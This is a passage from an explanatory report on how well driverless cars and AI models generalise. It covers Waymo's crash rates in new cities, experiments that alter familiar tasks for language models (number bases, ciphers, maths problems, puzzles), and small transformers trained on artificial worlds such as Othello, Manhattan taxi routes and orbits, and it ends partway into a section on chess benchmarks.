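Opening in a new city, most recently Atlanta, is the closest thing to a test of generalisation in these data. Waymo (2026) reported that over the first 5.4 million miles there, its cars had 94% fewer airbag crashes and 86% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark, both statistically significant differences. The cars had no serious-injury crashes, but human drivers would have had only about 1.2 over that distance, so this is little evidence that the cars are safer.

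Percentages can mislead because they also depend on how dangerous each city is for human drivers. Waymo's own injury rate measures more directly how its cars adapt, and it ranges only from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles across the five areas, while the human benchmark ranges from 1.95 to 6.71. Atlanta's rate of 0.81 is slightly above the fleet average, but it is based on only about seven crashes, so the difference could be chance. In Austin, where the IIHS study found two crashes in a little over half a million miles, the cars have since driven 21 million miles and have the lowest injury rate of the five.

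This is good evidence that Waymo's safety carries over to other large, warm American cities. But the shift is mild, and the image experiments also found that performance usually carries over under mild shifts. Waymo also maps and tests in a city before removing the human driver, and chooses when to open. The results therefore show that the company can prepare its cars for a new city, but they don't show that the software could drive safely there without preparation.

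Waymo leaves a city out of its comparison until its cars have driven enough miles there. It had opened its service to everyone in Dallas and Houston by the end of August 2026, but neither city was in its September update. In July it was preparing to run cars without a human driver in Denver, where winter would be a harder test.

### Other operators

No similar crash rate exists for Waymo's competitors, because they publish few or no mileage figures. Joseph Young, a spokesman for IIHS, told Zipper that there was not enough data to draw conclusions about the driverless services of Tesla or Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. Tesla's mileage total for its supervised system would not help, since a person is watching the road.

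Of the crashes in the IIHS sample that people would probably have reported to the police, 41 involved driverless Cruise cars and 64 involved Waymo's. Without Cruise's mileage, we can't tell from these counts which company's cars crashed more often. The researchers thought that Cruise's car was or may have been the main contributor in 22% of its crashes, compared with 16% for Waymo, but with so few crashes this difference could be due to chance. Waymo's results don't show that driverless cars in general are safe.

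### How a low average and strange failures fit together

Most human crashes happen in ordinary situations, such as when a driver misjudges a gap at a junction or looks at a phone while the car ahead brakes. A system that watches in every direction and never gets tired can prevent many of these crashes even if it isn't good at handling unusual situations. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 expected from the benchmark. In the IIHS study, they rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers, although this figure is based on only two crashes.

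Unusual situations are too rare to cancel this advantage. Over 271.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had about 841 fewer injury crashes than they would have had at the benchmark rate. They could have had several hundred more injury crashes in floods or work zones and still had a lower average rate than human drivers. A fleet can therefore have a low average crash rate even if its cars fail nearly every time in some uncommon situation.

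Many of the strange failures also cause no crash. Waymo reported no crashes from the closed freeway lanes in the autumn or from the school bus fault. A car that blocks a junction during a power cut may delay an ambulance, but it doesn't add to the crash rate. Austin, for example, has the lowest injury rate of Waymo's five areas but the longest public list of illegally passed school buses. This may partly be luck, since a car that passes a stopped bus will hit a child only if one happens to be crossing.

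Koopman expects the public to compare robotaxis with human drivers incident by incident, and he considers that comparison valid but a statistical one invalid. He is right that a school district cannot learn from an average whether the cars will stop for its buses. But investigations cover only crashes that happened, so judging by incidents alone would leave out the hundreds of injuries the cars have probably prevented.

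Operators also withdraw from conditions their cars can't handle. Waymo now keeps its cars away from fast roads that might flood, while the human benchmark includes people who drove through the storm. The crash rate can stay low, or fall, without the software getting better at handling deep water.

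## Experiments that alter familiar tasks for language models

When a driverless car fails on the road, several things are often unusual at once, and investigators have to work out which mattered. Researchers who study language models can change one thing at a time. They take a task that a model does well, change a convention or the wording without changing the skill required, and measure how far the score falls. If the model has learned the general skill, its score should fall little, if at all. A large fall suggests that the model relied partly on something specific to the familiar version.

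### Addition in base 9

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) tested four language models on ordinary and altered versions of 11 tasks, such as adding two-digit numbers in different number bases.

Addition works the same way in base 9 as in base 10, except that the digits stop at 8, so a column carries when it reaches nine instead of ten. To add 27 and 35 in base 9, we first add 7 and 5. The sum is twelve, which is one nine and three left over, so we write 3 and carry 1. The next column is 2 + 3 + 1 = 6, and the answer is 63. In base 10 the same digits give 62.

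GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, got 100% of the base-10 sums right and 23.4% of the base-9 sums. When the prompt told it to think step by step, the scores were 98.2% and 38.6%. To check whether GPT-4 was following the instruction to use base 9, Wu and colleagues also asked it which number comes after a given one in that base. It got 90% of these questions right, so failure to follow the instruction can explain only a small part of the drop.

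Scores in other bases suggest that the difficulty of base-9 addition itself isn't the main reason, though it may contribute. Answering directly, GPT-4 scored 82.3% in base 8 and 63.0% in base 16, but only 38.4% in base 11. Base 11 ought to be easier than base 16, since it needs one extra digit rather than six. But programmers use bases 8 and 16, while hardly anyone uses 9 or 11.

Wu and colleagues found a similar result in chess when they swapped the starting positions of the knights and bishops and asked whether short openings were legal. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 87.8% to 53.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, although it could correctly say where the pieces now stood. Its accuracy fell less, from 98.8% to 82.7%, on logic problems whose premises contradicted common sense.

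GPT-4 had learned some of the general skill. With 16 worked examples in the prompt, its base-9 accuracy rose from 38.6% to 88.4% without further training. Models that did better on the ordinary version of a task usually did better on the altered one, much as Miller and colleagues found for image classifiers. Wu and colleagues therefore treat reasoning and reciting as two ends of a continuum.

### Common and rare versions of a task

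*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) uses the way language models are trained to predict where they will fail. A model trained to predict internet text should do better on tasks that appear often in that text, and on questions whose correct answer is a likely piece of text.

One test used shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 3, "cat" becomes "fdw". GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. A person who could decode shifts of 1 and 3 by counting letters could also decode a shift of 2. Across all 25 shifts, GPT-4 scored at least 50% on shifts of 1, 3 and 13 and below 3% on the rest. A shift of 3 appears in many accounts of ciphers because Julius Caesar used it, and online forums use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers.

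GPT-4 put 80% of word lists into alphabetical order correctly but only 32% into reverse alphabetical order. It sorted 82% of number lists correctly in ascending order and 80% in descending order, so it had no general trouble with sorting backwards. In a large collection of web text, alphabetical order is mentioned about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, while ascending and descending order are mentioned about equally often.

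GPT-4 was also more accurate when the answer was likely text. With a shift of 13, it decoded 51% of ordinary sentences but only 13% of jumbled word sequences. McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule. A system that predicts text should favour the output for which P(input | output) × P(output) is largest. If the model could decode perfectly, the first factor would be zero for every wrong sentence and the second would not matter. But if its decoding is slightly uncertain, the first factor might be only nine times larger for the right sentence than for a wrong one. If the wrong sentence is 100 times more likely as ordinary text, its product is about 11 times larger, so the model should favour it. In one test with a shift of 12, GPT-4 answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet" when the hidden sentence was about something not being exactly planned from the beginning.

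In most of these tests, the models answered without first working through the steps. McCoy and colleagues claimed only that rare versions are harder for such models, not impossible. A year later, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested o1-preview, an early reasoning model that OpenAI had trained to write out a long chain of steps before answering. They found that most of the penalty for rare tasks had gone. GPT-4 had correctly formed acronyms from the first letters of words 76% of the time and from the second letters 3% of the time, while o1-preview scored 100% and 99.9%.

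Some of those tests had become too easy to reveal a difference. When every word in a list began with "i", to make sorting harder, o1-preview was again better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order. Its accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely. Later models are much more capable with ciphers. AFP reported that people used general-purpose models to solve dozens of historical ciphers in the autumn of 2026.

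### School mathematics with new numbers and idle details

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) made templates from 100 questions in GSM8K, a popular set of school math word problems, and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Most of the 25 models they tested scored lower on the new versions. Google's small model Gemma 2 9B fell from 87% to 79.1%, while GPT-4o fell only from 95% to 94.9%. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that some original questions might have leaked into the models' training data.

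This part of the study is weak. A score on 100 questions is imprecise, and o1-preview's fall from 96% to 92.7% is within the margin of error of about four points. In a revised version of the paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues grant that the falls are not statistically significant under a test their critics prefer. The fact that so many models did worse adds little evidence, because they all answered the same 100 original questions. If those happened to be slightly easier than the new versions, every model would tend to score lower on the new ones. The new versions had somewhat larger numbers, though the two models Mirzadeh and colleagues checked could add numbers of that size almost perfectly.

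Mirzadeh and colleagues found a much larger effect from a second alteration, which added a detail that sounded relevant but did not change the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The size of the kiwis does not affect the total, which is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Over the whole set of altered problems, o1-preview scored 77.4%, GPT-4o 63.1% and Microsoft's small model Phi-3-mini 18.0%.

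These falls are too large to be due to chance, but brittleness may not explain all of them, since some of the questions might mislead people too. One question is how much more some loaves cost than some muffins "if we plan to donate" a few of each, and a careful reader could wonder whether to exclude the donated ones. School problems rarely contain irrelevant details, so pupils learn to use every number they are given. Mirzadeh and colleagues did not test people, so we can't tell how much a competent person's score would have fallen compared with o1-preview's 15 points.

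### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), the next study from the same group at Apple, kept the rules of four puzzles fixed and made the puzzles larger. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks and 1,023 for ten. The models had to write out the moves and could use up to 64,000 tokens.

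Shojaee and colleagues compared reasoning models with versions of the same models that answered without a long chain of steps. On small puzzles, the versions without a long chain did as well or better. On medium ones, the reasoning models did better, and on large ones both scored zero. As the puzzles approached the size at which the reasoning models failed, those models also began to use fewer tokens, though they were well below the token limit. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed a general ability to solve planning problems.

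The best-known reply, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), argues that the test confused the ability to reason with the ability to write out an answer. The paper credits Anthropic's model Claude Opus with most of the writing.

The *Comment* first objects that some answers are too long for any model to write within the token limit. If each move takes ten tokens, a solution for 13 disks takes about 82,000 tokens, which exceeds the limit. But ten disks would take only about 10,000, so the limit alone does not explain failures on smaller puzzles. The *Comment* adds that models have some awareness of their own limits, which might lead them to cut a long answer short. Both this explanation and the original interpretation would fit the falling token use.

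Rare errors could also make the score collapse. If a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time and never corrects an error, it will solve the puzzle with seven disks in 88% of attempts, with ten disks in 36% and with twelve in under 2%. The score falls steeply even though the model is equally accurate on every move. This is a simple version of the compounding errors that Ross and Bagnell analysed.

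The second objection is that some puzzles had no solution. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is there. Shojaee and colleagues used a boat that held three people whenever there were more than three pairs. Mathematicians have long known that six or more pairs cannot cross in such a boat, so a model that fails to find a solution has made no mistake. But the models also failed on versions that can be solved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could not get three pairs across, which takes 11 moves, although it nearly always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31.

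The third objection is that a list of moves is only one way to express a solution. A solver can move n disks by moving the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moving the largest disk, and then moving the n − 1 back on top of it. A program of a few lines can use this rule to print the moves for any number of disks. A model that writes the program evidently has the method, even if it would make a mistake partway through listing a thousand moves. However, the program appears in many textbooks, so the model may be recalling it, which would not show that it could solve an unfamiliar puzzle.

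The objections undermine the claim of a fundamental limit on reasoning, because slips, answer length or impossible puzzles could also make accuracy fall steeply to zero. But the reasoning models of early 2025 were still unreliable at carrying out long procedures by hand. The contrast between River Crossing and the Tower of Hanoi also still holds, and it fits the findings of McCoy and colleagues, since the Tower of Hanoi is probably much more common in training text. This contrast may not apply to current models, however, since GPT-6.2 has scored 100% on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3.

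### Typos and absurd football in 2026

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, changed only how the tasks' questions were written. They added typos and irrelevant context, split or merged words, put stray quotation marks or blank lines around questions, and paraphrased them. Human experts and a language model checked samples of the altered questions, and 99.8% of those judged still contained everything needed for the answer.

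The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points, averaged over six multiple-choice tests. For each type of change, it shows the largest loss from any variant.

| Model | Typos and other word changes | Stray characters around the question | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3, 32 billion parameters | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
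| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

These figures are a little too high, because the lowest of several scores will often be below the original by chance. Still, they suggest that larger and newer models handle stray characters much better but misspelled or broken words only slightly better. Under three of the most damaging word changes, step-by-step reasoning reduced Claude Opus 4.5's average loss only from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

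Romanou and colleagues also estimated how much of the variation in a model's results comes from wording. Suppose a model answers one question correctly in all ten of its versions and another in five of ten. If correct answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, the variance of all 20 results is 0.1875. Differences between versions of the same question contribute 0.125 of this and the difference between the two questions contributes 0.0625, so wording accounts for two thirds. In the real tests, wording accounted for about half of the variance for most of the open models and over a quarter for the commercial ones. Each model answered each version only once, so random differences between runs inflate these shares. A high share doesn't mean that a model is often wrong, since a model that makes few errors may make most of them on particular wordings.

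In *Absurd World*, Albright, Muktadir and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models a written commentary on a penalty shootout and asked who had won. In the games with altered rules, a team might score by missing the net, the lowest score might win, or the players might shoot the net into the ball. These changes don't make it harder to count five shots for each team.

The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and an Nvidia version of Llama, were right every time under all seven sets of rules. So was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the study classed as a cheap non-reasoning model. The weakest model, Google's older Gemma 2, fell from 81% under normal rules to 48% under the rules where misses scored. The reasoning models did much better here than GPT-4 did on the altered chess openings, though counting goals is also a much easier task.

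Nearly all the models did worse when the prompt included three solved examples. DeepSeek-R1's score fell to between 88% and 98%, depending on the rules. Albright and colleagues call this unexpected, but their experimental design probably caused part of the drop. They drew the examples and the final question from the half of the games that models had most often got wrong, so the test with examples was harder. This explanation is less convincing for the two reasoning models, which had made no mistakes on any game.

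Neither study tested the leading models of late 2026, and *Brittlebench* ran GPT-5 with almost no reasoning. In the models tested, a stated change of rules no longer hurt performance much if the model reasoned first and the task was simple. Messy wording still lowered scores by a few points.

Song, Han and Goodman (2026) survey hundreds of such findings in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*. They distinguish three types of failure: those that affect many kinds of task, those confined to one domain, and unstable performance when a task changes slightly. The third type appears in tests of whether a model can infer what someone else believes. Early models mostly failed these tests, and newer ones pass many standard versions but can still fail after small changes. Because the survey collects failures, it cannot show how often models succeed, and many of its examples concern models that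 developers have since replaced.

Song and colleagues report two common explanations for these weaknesses. One is that the mechanism a model uses to weigh different parts of a text distributes its weight too widely on complex tasks. The other is that next-token prediction rewards completing familiar patterns over deliberate reasoning. The second explanation fits GPT-4's results with ciphers and number bases, but it can't be the full explanation. McCoy and colleagues think that OpenAI probably trained o1-preview on next-token prediction too, and that model still formed the rare acronyms almost perfectly. Later training can therefore remove some of these weaknesses.

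### What an altered task can isolate

Comparing a model's sums in base 9 and base 10 isolates a cause better than a crash investigation can. Wu and colleagues gave the same model the same kind of sum and changed only the base. Waymo's cars, by contrast, met different closures in April, May and October while running different software, so nobody outside the company can tell which difference mattered. The researchers could also run 1,000 sums in each base, while investigators rarely have more than a few similar crashes.

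The method depends on the two versions of a task being equally hard, which is difficult to guarantee. For example, a musician naming a note in a melody that has been moved to another key may first recall it in the original key and then convert it, which adds a step. The most convincing experiments, such as those with base 8 or descending numbers, include a comparison that separates the effect of difficulty from that of familiarity. *GSM-Symbolic* has no such comparison for the irrelevant details it adds to problems.

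People also do worse on altered tasks. Most adults recite the alphabet backwards much more slowly than forwards. Wu and colleagues expect that people might make more errors in an unfamiliar version when short of time but could adapt if they had enough, though they did not test this. Without human scores, a fall in accuracy shows that a model depends on familiarity, but not that it does so more than a person would.

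Published tests also become less useful as developers train models on them, deliberately or not. Shojaee and colleagues found that models did worse on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, than on the 2024 AIME, although human contestants did better in 2025. The most likely explanation is that the 2024 questions were in the models' training data. Altered tasks can leak in the same way, and a model trained on one alteration may still fail at the next. After Mirzadeh and colleagues trained the small model Phi-3.5 on 10,000 problems with one extra condition, it became slightly better at such problems but worse at problems with two extra conditions.

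The biggest gap in these experiments is that outsiders don't know what data the models were trained on. McCoy and colleagues estimated how common each cipher was from public web text, where a shift of 13 is by far the most frequent. But GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3, perhaps because OpenAI's data had a different mix of documents. The altered tasks may also be in the training data, in which case performance could drop more on a truly new task than it did in these experiments. To know exactly what a model was trained on, researchers have to train one from scratch.

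## Experiments that train small models on a fully known world

Researchers can train a network from scratch only on data from a small artificial world, such as a board game or a street map, so that they know exactly which cases it has never seen. They also know the world's rules, so they can check whether the network learned them or only learned shortcuts.

Many of these experiments test whether a network that learns to predict a sequence also learns a model of whatever produced it. In the working definition from *MetaOthello* (2026), such a *world model* is an internal representation from which one could reconstruct the current state of the world behind the data, such as the position of every piece on a board.

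### Othello-GPT

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on 20 million random games of Othello. Two players place discs on an 8×8 board, and every move must trap and flip at least one of the opponent's discs. The network, called Othello-GPT, received only lists of moves, with no rules and no picture of a board. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time.

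Li and colleagues chose one of Othello's four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data. The model's error rate on unseen games was still only 0.02%, so memorising games cannot explain its accuracy.

To look for a representation of the board inside Othello-GPT, Li and colleagues trained a smaller network, called a probe, to predict the contents of each square from Othello-GPT's internal activity. The best probe got 1.7% of squares wrong, compared with about 26% for a probe trained on the activity of an untrained network. But a probe can pick up information that a network never uses. The researchers therefore altered the internal activity until the probe's output showed a disc of the other colour on one square. Othello-GPT's predictions shifted towards the moves that were legal on the altered board, so it was using the representation.

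Later work strengthened the result. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that the network encodes each disc as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. This encoding is simple enough that researchers can change it by adding a list of numbers to the network's internal activity. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) found representations of the board layout in seven language models trained on the game.

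### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Counting how many of a model's moves are legal can be too easy a test. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of Connect 4 with seven columns of 1,000 spaces each, played until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no record of the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

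Researchers trained transformers on routes through Manhattan, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets in their data. Each example gave a start and a destination from real taxi records, followed by a list of compass directions such as N, NW and E. One model learned from 2.9 million shortest routes, another from 31 million nearly shortest routes, and a third from 91 million random routes. For pairs of starts and destinations that were not in the training data, the models gave valid routes 96% to 99% of the time. The model trained on shortest routes found the shortest route in 97% of cases.

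Vafa and colleagues devised two tests of whether the model produced these routes from a coherent map. Suppose two taxis reach the same corner by different roads and are heading for the same place. Any directions valid for one are valid for the other, so a model with a coherent map should accept the same continuations for both. If the taxis are at different corners, the model should accept some directions for one that it rejects for the other. In both tests, the model "accepts" a continuation if it gives every turn a probability above 1%.

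They also forced detours. At each turn, with a set probability, they replaced the model's choice with a random valid one that still left a way to reach the destination. In the table, a model with a perfect map would score 1.00 on both tests and 100% with any number of detours.

| Training routes | Same corner, same continuations | Different corners told apart | Valid routes, no detours | Detours at 10% of turns | Detours at 75% of turns |
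|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 8% | 0% |
| Nearly shortest | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 3% | 0% |
| Random | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% | 74% |

For the model trained on shortest routes, a single detour was apparently enough to make a trip fail in most cases. Its training routes averaged about 38 turns, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, about a third of trips would include at least one. When the detour was always the valid turn that the model rated lowest, about a third of trips failed. As in the kart-racing experiment, the training data lacked examples of recovery, because shortest routes never include a wrong turn.

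Finally, Vafa and colleagues used the directions from the model trained on random routes to draw a street map. They kept the real intersections and added a false street only when no real one could fit the model's directions. The map included streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would need flyovers. To check whether random errors could produce these false streets, they added errors to correct routes at the same rate as the model made them. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one.

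### Inside the taxi model

That drawing did not accurately reflect what was inside the model. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, re-examined the model trained on random routes. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell at least 90% of the time from the model's internal activity that the taxi was there. They also "teleported" the taxi by replacing the internal pattern for one intersection with that for another. In 93% of 200 test scenes, the model then chose the turn that led to the goal from the new location, which it never did without the replacement.

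Beckmann and colleagues concluded that the model's map was mostly accurate and that the errors arose when it lost track of its location. Its patterns for different intersections overlap, so when the signal for the right intersection weakens, the model can mistake it for another. The signal was weakest when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 moves from its goal. Such situations made up 0.1% of data resembling the training routes but 5.4% of the map-drawing test. When the researchers strengthened the right signal throughout each trip, the success rate in a test with forced detours rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. This supports their explanation, though many failures remained.

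So Vafa and colleagues were right that this model was fragile, but its tangled drawing did not reflect a tangled internal map. In the models trained on shortest and nearly shortest routes, however, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 13% and 17% of intersections, respectively.

Some of the fragility was also due to short training. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained a network on the random routes for six passes instead of one. With detours at 75% of turns, it succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 74% in the original study. Success reached 95% when they also trained the network to predict its own next internal state, or to predict several directions at once. The implied map still contained some false streets.

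### Orbits without a law of gravity

Kepler could predict a planet's position from the shape of its orbit, but Newton's law of gravity also explained why planets move that way, and it applied to falling objects on Earth. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer that predicts orbits also learns Newton's law. They trained a model with 109 million parameters (adjustable weights) on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

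To find out what else it had learned, they used an *inductive-bias probe*. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to extend a few examples in one way and not another. The method is easiest to follow in one of their simpler worlds, a line of five positions on which a marker moves left, moves right or stays put:

1. Give each position a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Briefly train the model further on 100 examples, each pairing a sequence of moves with the label of the position where it ends.
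3. Ask the model to label new sequences.
4. Repeat with 100 different sets of labels.

A model that extrapolates from positions should give two sequences the same label whenever they end at the same position, and often different labels when they end at different positions. The transformer scored 0.48 on the first test and 0.68 on the second, where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect, although its ordinary predictions on this world were always legal. Networks that update a running summary after each move scored higher on both tests.

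For orbits, the state consists of masses, relative positions and velocities, and the transformer again extrapolated poorly. Vafa and colleagues then trained it further to output the force of gravity and searched for the formula that best fitted its answers. By Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The search produced a different wrong formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. The same search found the right law every time when applied to the answers of a simple method that had access to the true state.

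That comparison is somewhat unfair, because a planet's own mass barely affects its orbit, so the transformer could not have inferred it from positions. But Vafa and colleagues also used pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses affect the orbits, and the formula was still wrong.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found two reasons for the failure. The earlier study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours, and it never fully did. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead and added noise during training to stop small errors from building up. Their model then represented the dimensions of each ellipse almost perfectly, but force less accurately.

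The other reason was that the model could see too much of the past. In Newton's physics, for a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line. A model given only two positions must therefore compute the acceleration, which is force divided by mass, whereas a model given 100 positions can fit an ellipse and extend it. When Liu and colleagues limited their model to two positions, it developed a nearly exact representation of force. However, the model given more positions made better predictions, so training on prediction alone would not favor Newton's method over Kepler's. The researchers also chose two positions because they already knew the law, and someone looking for an unknown law could not choose on that basis.

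### Reasoning about strings of letters

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, studied models that write out intermediate steps before answering. The models' world consists of strings of letters and two operations. One operation moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, which turns APPLE into NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, which turns APPLE into PPLEA. Each training example applied two operations in a row and showed the string after each.

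The models got 100% of problems right on the combinations of operations they had trained on. When they had trained on three of the four possible combinations, they got 0.01% right on the fourth, which was to move the first letter to the end twice. They wrote the intermediate step correctly and then gave the wrong answer. Models trained on the two operations in one order and tested on them in the other wrote the wrong steps but gave the right answer, because the order of these two operations does not affect the result.

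Changes in length and format also caused failures. Models trained on four-letter strings failed on strings of three or five letters, often adding or dropping letters to reach four. Models also failed on problems with a different number of operations from those in their training. Inserting a stray token into a question did more harm than deleting or replacing one.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning is "a brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. The evidence is strong for their models, but the training data were extremely narrow. If every training string has four letters, a rule of always writing four letters fits the data as well as any other. The failures were also easy to repair with further training in which only about 0.015% of the examples showed the new combination. The researchers found similar trends when they further trained two existing language models,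 with 8 and 14 billion parameters, on these puzzles. This extends the result to models that had learned from ordinary text, although the narrow extra training may itself have taught them a fixed format.

### When models infer what they have not seen

In *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, Detkov and Thomson (2026) looked for conditions in which a network works out facts missing from its training data. In one of their worlds, the actions "left" and "right" connect 1,024 states, and each action undoes the other. If "left" leads from state 2 to state 1, then "right" must lead from state 1 to state 2. They withheld 10% of one action's moves from training and tested the network on those moves.

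In ordinary training, the network saw every state along a path and predicted the next one. It learned the moves it saw but got fewer than 1% of the withheld moves right. When it trained on the same paths with the intermediate states hidden, it had to predict where "left, then right" led without seeing the state in between. Its accuracy on withheld moves then averaged 96% across three kinds of rule. Hiding the intermediate state helps because the network has to use its own result for the first action as the starting point for the second. This encourages it to represent a state the same way however it got there.

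The network had learned all the visible moves after 1,200 rounds of training, but took about 16,000 to get half of the withheld ones right. Researchers call such delayed generalisation *grokking*. Accuracy was 95% on moves that took one inference but 49% on those that took two, and neither kind of training taught the network that repeating one action a fixed number of times leads back to the start.

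Long training alone does not always teach a network to combine facts. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) tested whether a small network could combine two facts, such as working out who someone's grandmother is from two facts about parents, when neither fact had appeared in a combination during training. Accuracy stayed near zero with the original data but eventually became perfect after a change to the data. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) found that a network trained quickly on more examples of combined facts ended up with the same internal method as one trained for much longer on fewer.

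The taxi and Othello results also suggest that the choice of training data matters. A model trained on random taxi routes learned a much better map than one trained on shortest routes. When Vafa and colleagues forced detours in Othello, a network trained on random games played almost perfectly, while one trained on championship games failed immediately. This may be because expert behaviour covers fewer situations than random behaviour, but the random data sets were also much larger.

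### From small models to large ones

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, about 1,600 times as many as the orbit model and roughly 7,000 times as many as Othello-GPT. The leading developers do not publish the sizes of their current models.

Small models can still serve as counterexamples to general claims. Othello-GPT shows that next-token prediction can teach more than surface patterns, and the taxi models trained on shortest routes show that near-perfect prediction does not guarantee a good model of the world. But these counterexamples do not show how often larger systems fail.

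Making models larger did not by itself solve these problems in the range researchers tested. Zhao and colleagues found similar failures in models from 62,000 to 3 billion parameters. In the Manhattan experiment, a narrower network trained on random routes avoided illegal moves on 96.7% of trips, compared with 91.5% for the 1.5-billion-parameter one.

The breadth of training is probably a more important difference. A small model is trained only on its puzzle, while a large one is trained on text in which people combine, reverse and extend rules in many settings, and it may apply that to a new puzzle. Detkov and Thomson further trained language models with 4 to 14 billion parameters on articles about family relations. When the articles named the person in between ("Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera"), the models inferred none of the withheld relations, such as who was whose grandparent.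 When the articles left that person out ("Dana's parent's parent is Vera"), the models inferred 81% of them. Their earlier training on ordinary text had therefore not removed the weakness. However, the models had to answer from memory, which is harder than reasoning from facts in the prompt.

Incoherence has also shown up in large models. Vafa and colleagues gave GPT-4 puzzles about how three people were seated, and it solved every one that had a single solution. But when two sets of clues left the same seatings possible, it often gave different answers for the two sets about which further clues were allowed, and it scored 0.21 out of 1 for consistency. GPT-4 is an old model, so this result may not hold for current ones.

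Improvements found in a small world may also shrink outside it. Training a network to predict its own next internal state raised success with detours in Manhattan from 85% to 95%. When Teoh, Tomar and colleagues applied the method to a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, its average score on standard tests rose only from 58.8% to 59.2%. Those tests mostly measure ordinary performance, so they could have missed an improvement in unfamiliar conditions.

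Tests like these require researchers to know the rules of the model's world in advance, a limitation that Vafa and colleagues acknowledge. Nobody can write down the complete rules of city traffic or ordinary conversation, so researchers cannot check a driving system or a chatbot this way.

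## Language models tested on games, images, robots, shops and driving

Researchers can also give large commercial models tasks very different from working with text and compare their results with people's, but these results go out of date quickly. In March 2026 the best language model scored 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games, but by September one had scored nearly 100%. Old failures are therefore poor evidence about current models, though they can help show which part of a system went wrong and what later fixed it.

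### Chess played through text

Players write chess moves in short codes such as "e2e4", and the internet has a huge number of written games, so chess is fairly close to a language model's training domain. Yet most early models played it terribly. Saplin, an independent researcher, tested several against a program that picked its moves at random. The models could ask for a list of legal moves on every turn, but none of them won any of its 30 games.

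In *LLM CHESS*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) ran the same contest with 44 models. Models trained to reason at length won 45% of their games on average, and the rest won 0.7%. The weaker group lost 72% of their games because they kept giving invalid replies, such as illegal moves, or failed to make a move, and only 3% by checkmate. OpenAI's o3 won all 30 games with medium reasoning effort. With low effort, it played a chess engine and earned an Elo rating of 758, only slightly above average. A player rated 400 Elo points above an opponent should score about 91% against them.

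Leading models have since become much stronger. ChessBenchLLM estimates their ratings on the scale of the chess website Lichess, mostly from games against engines with known ratings. Each model receives the position as text, the moves so far and its own earlier reasoning. It gets one retry after an illegal move, and a second illegal move forfeits the game.

| Player | Released | Rating | Moves legal at first attempt | Games |
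|---|---|---|---|---|
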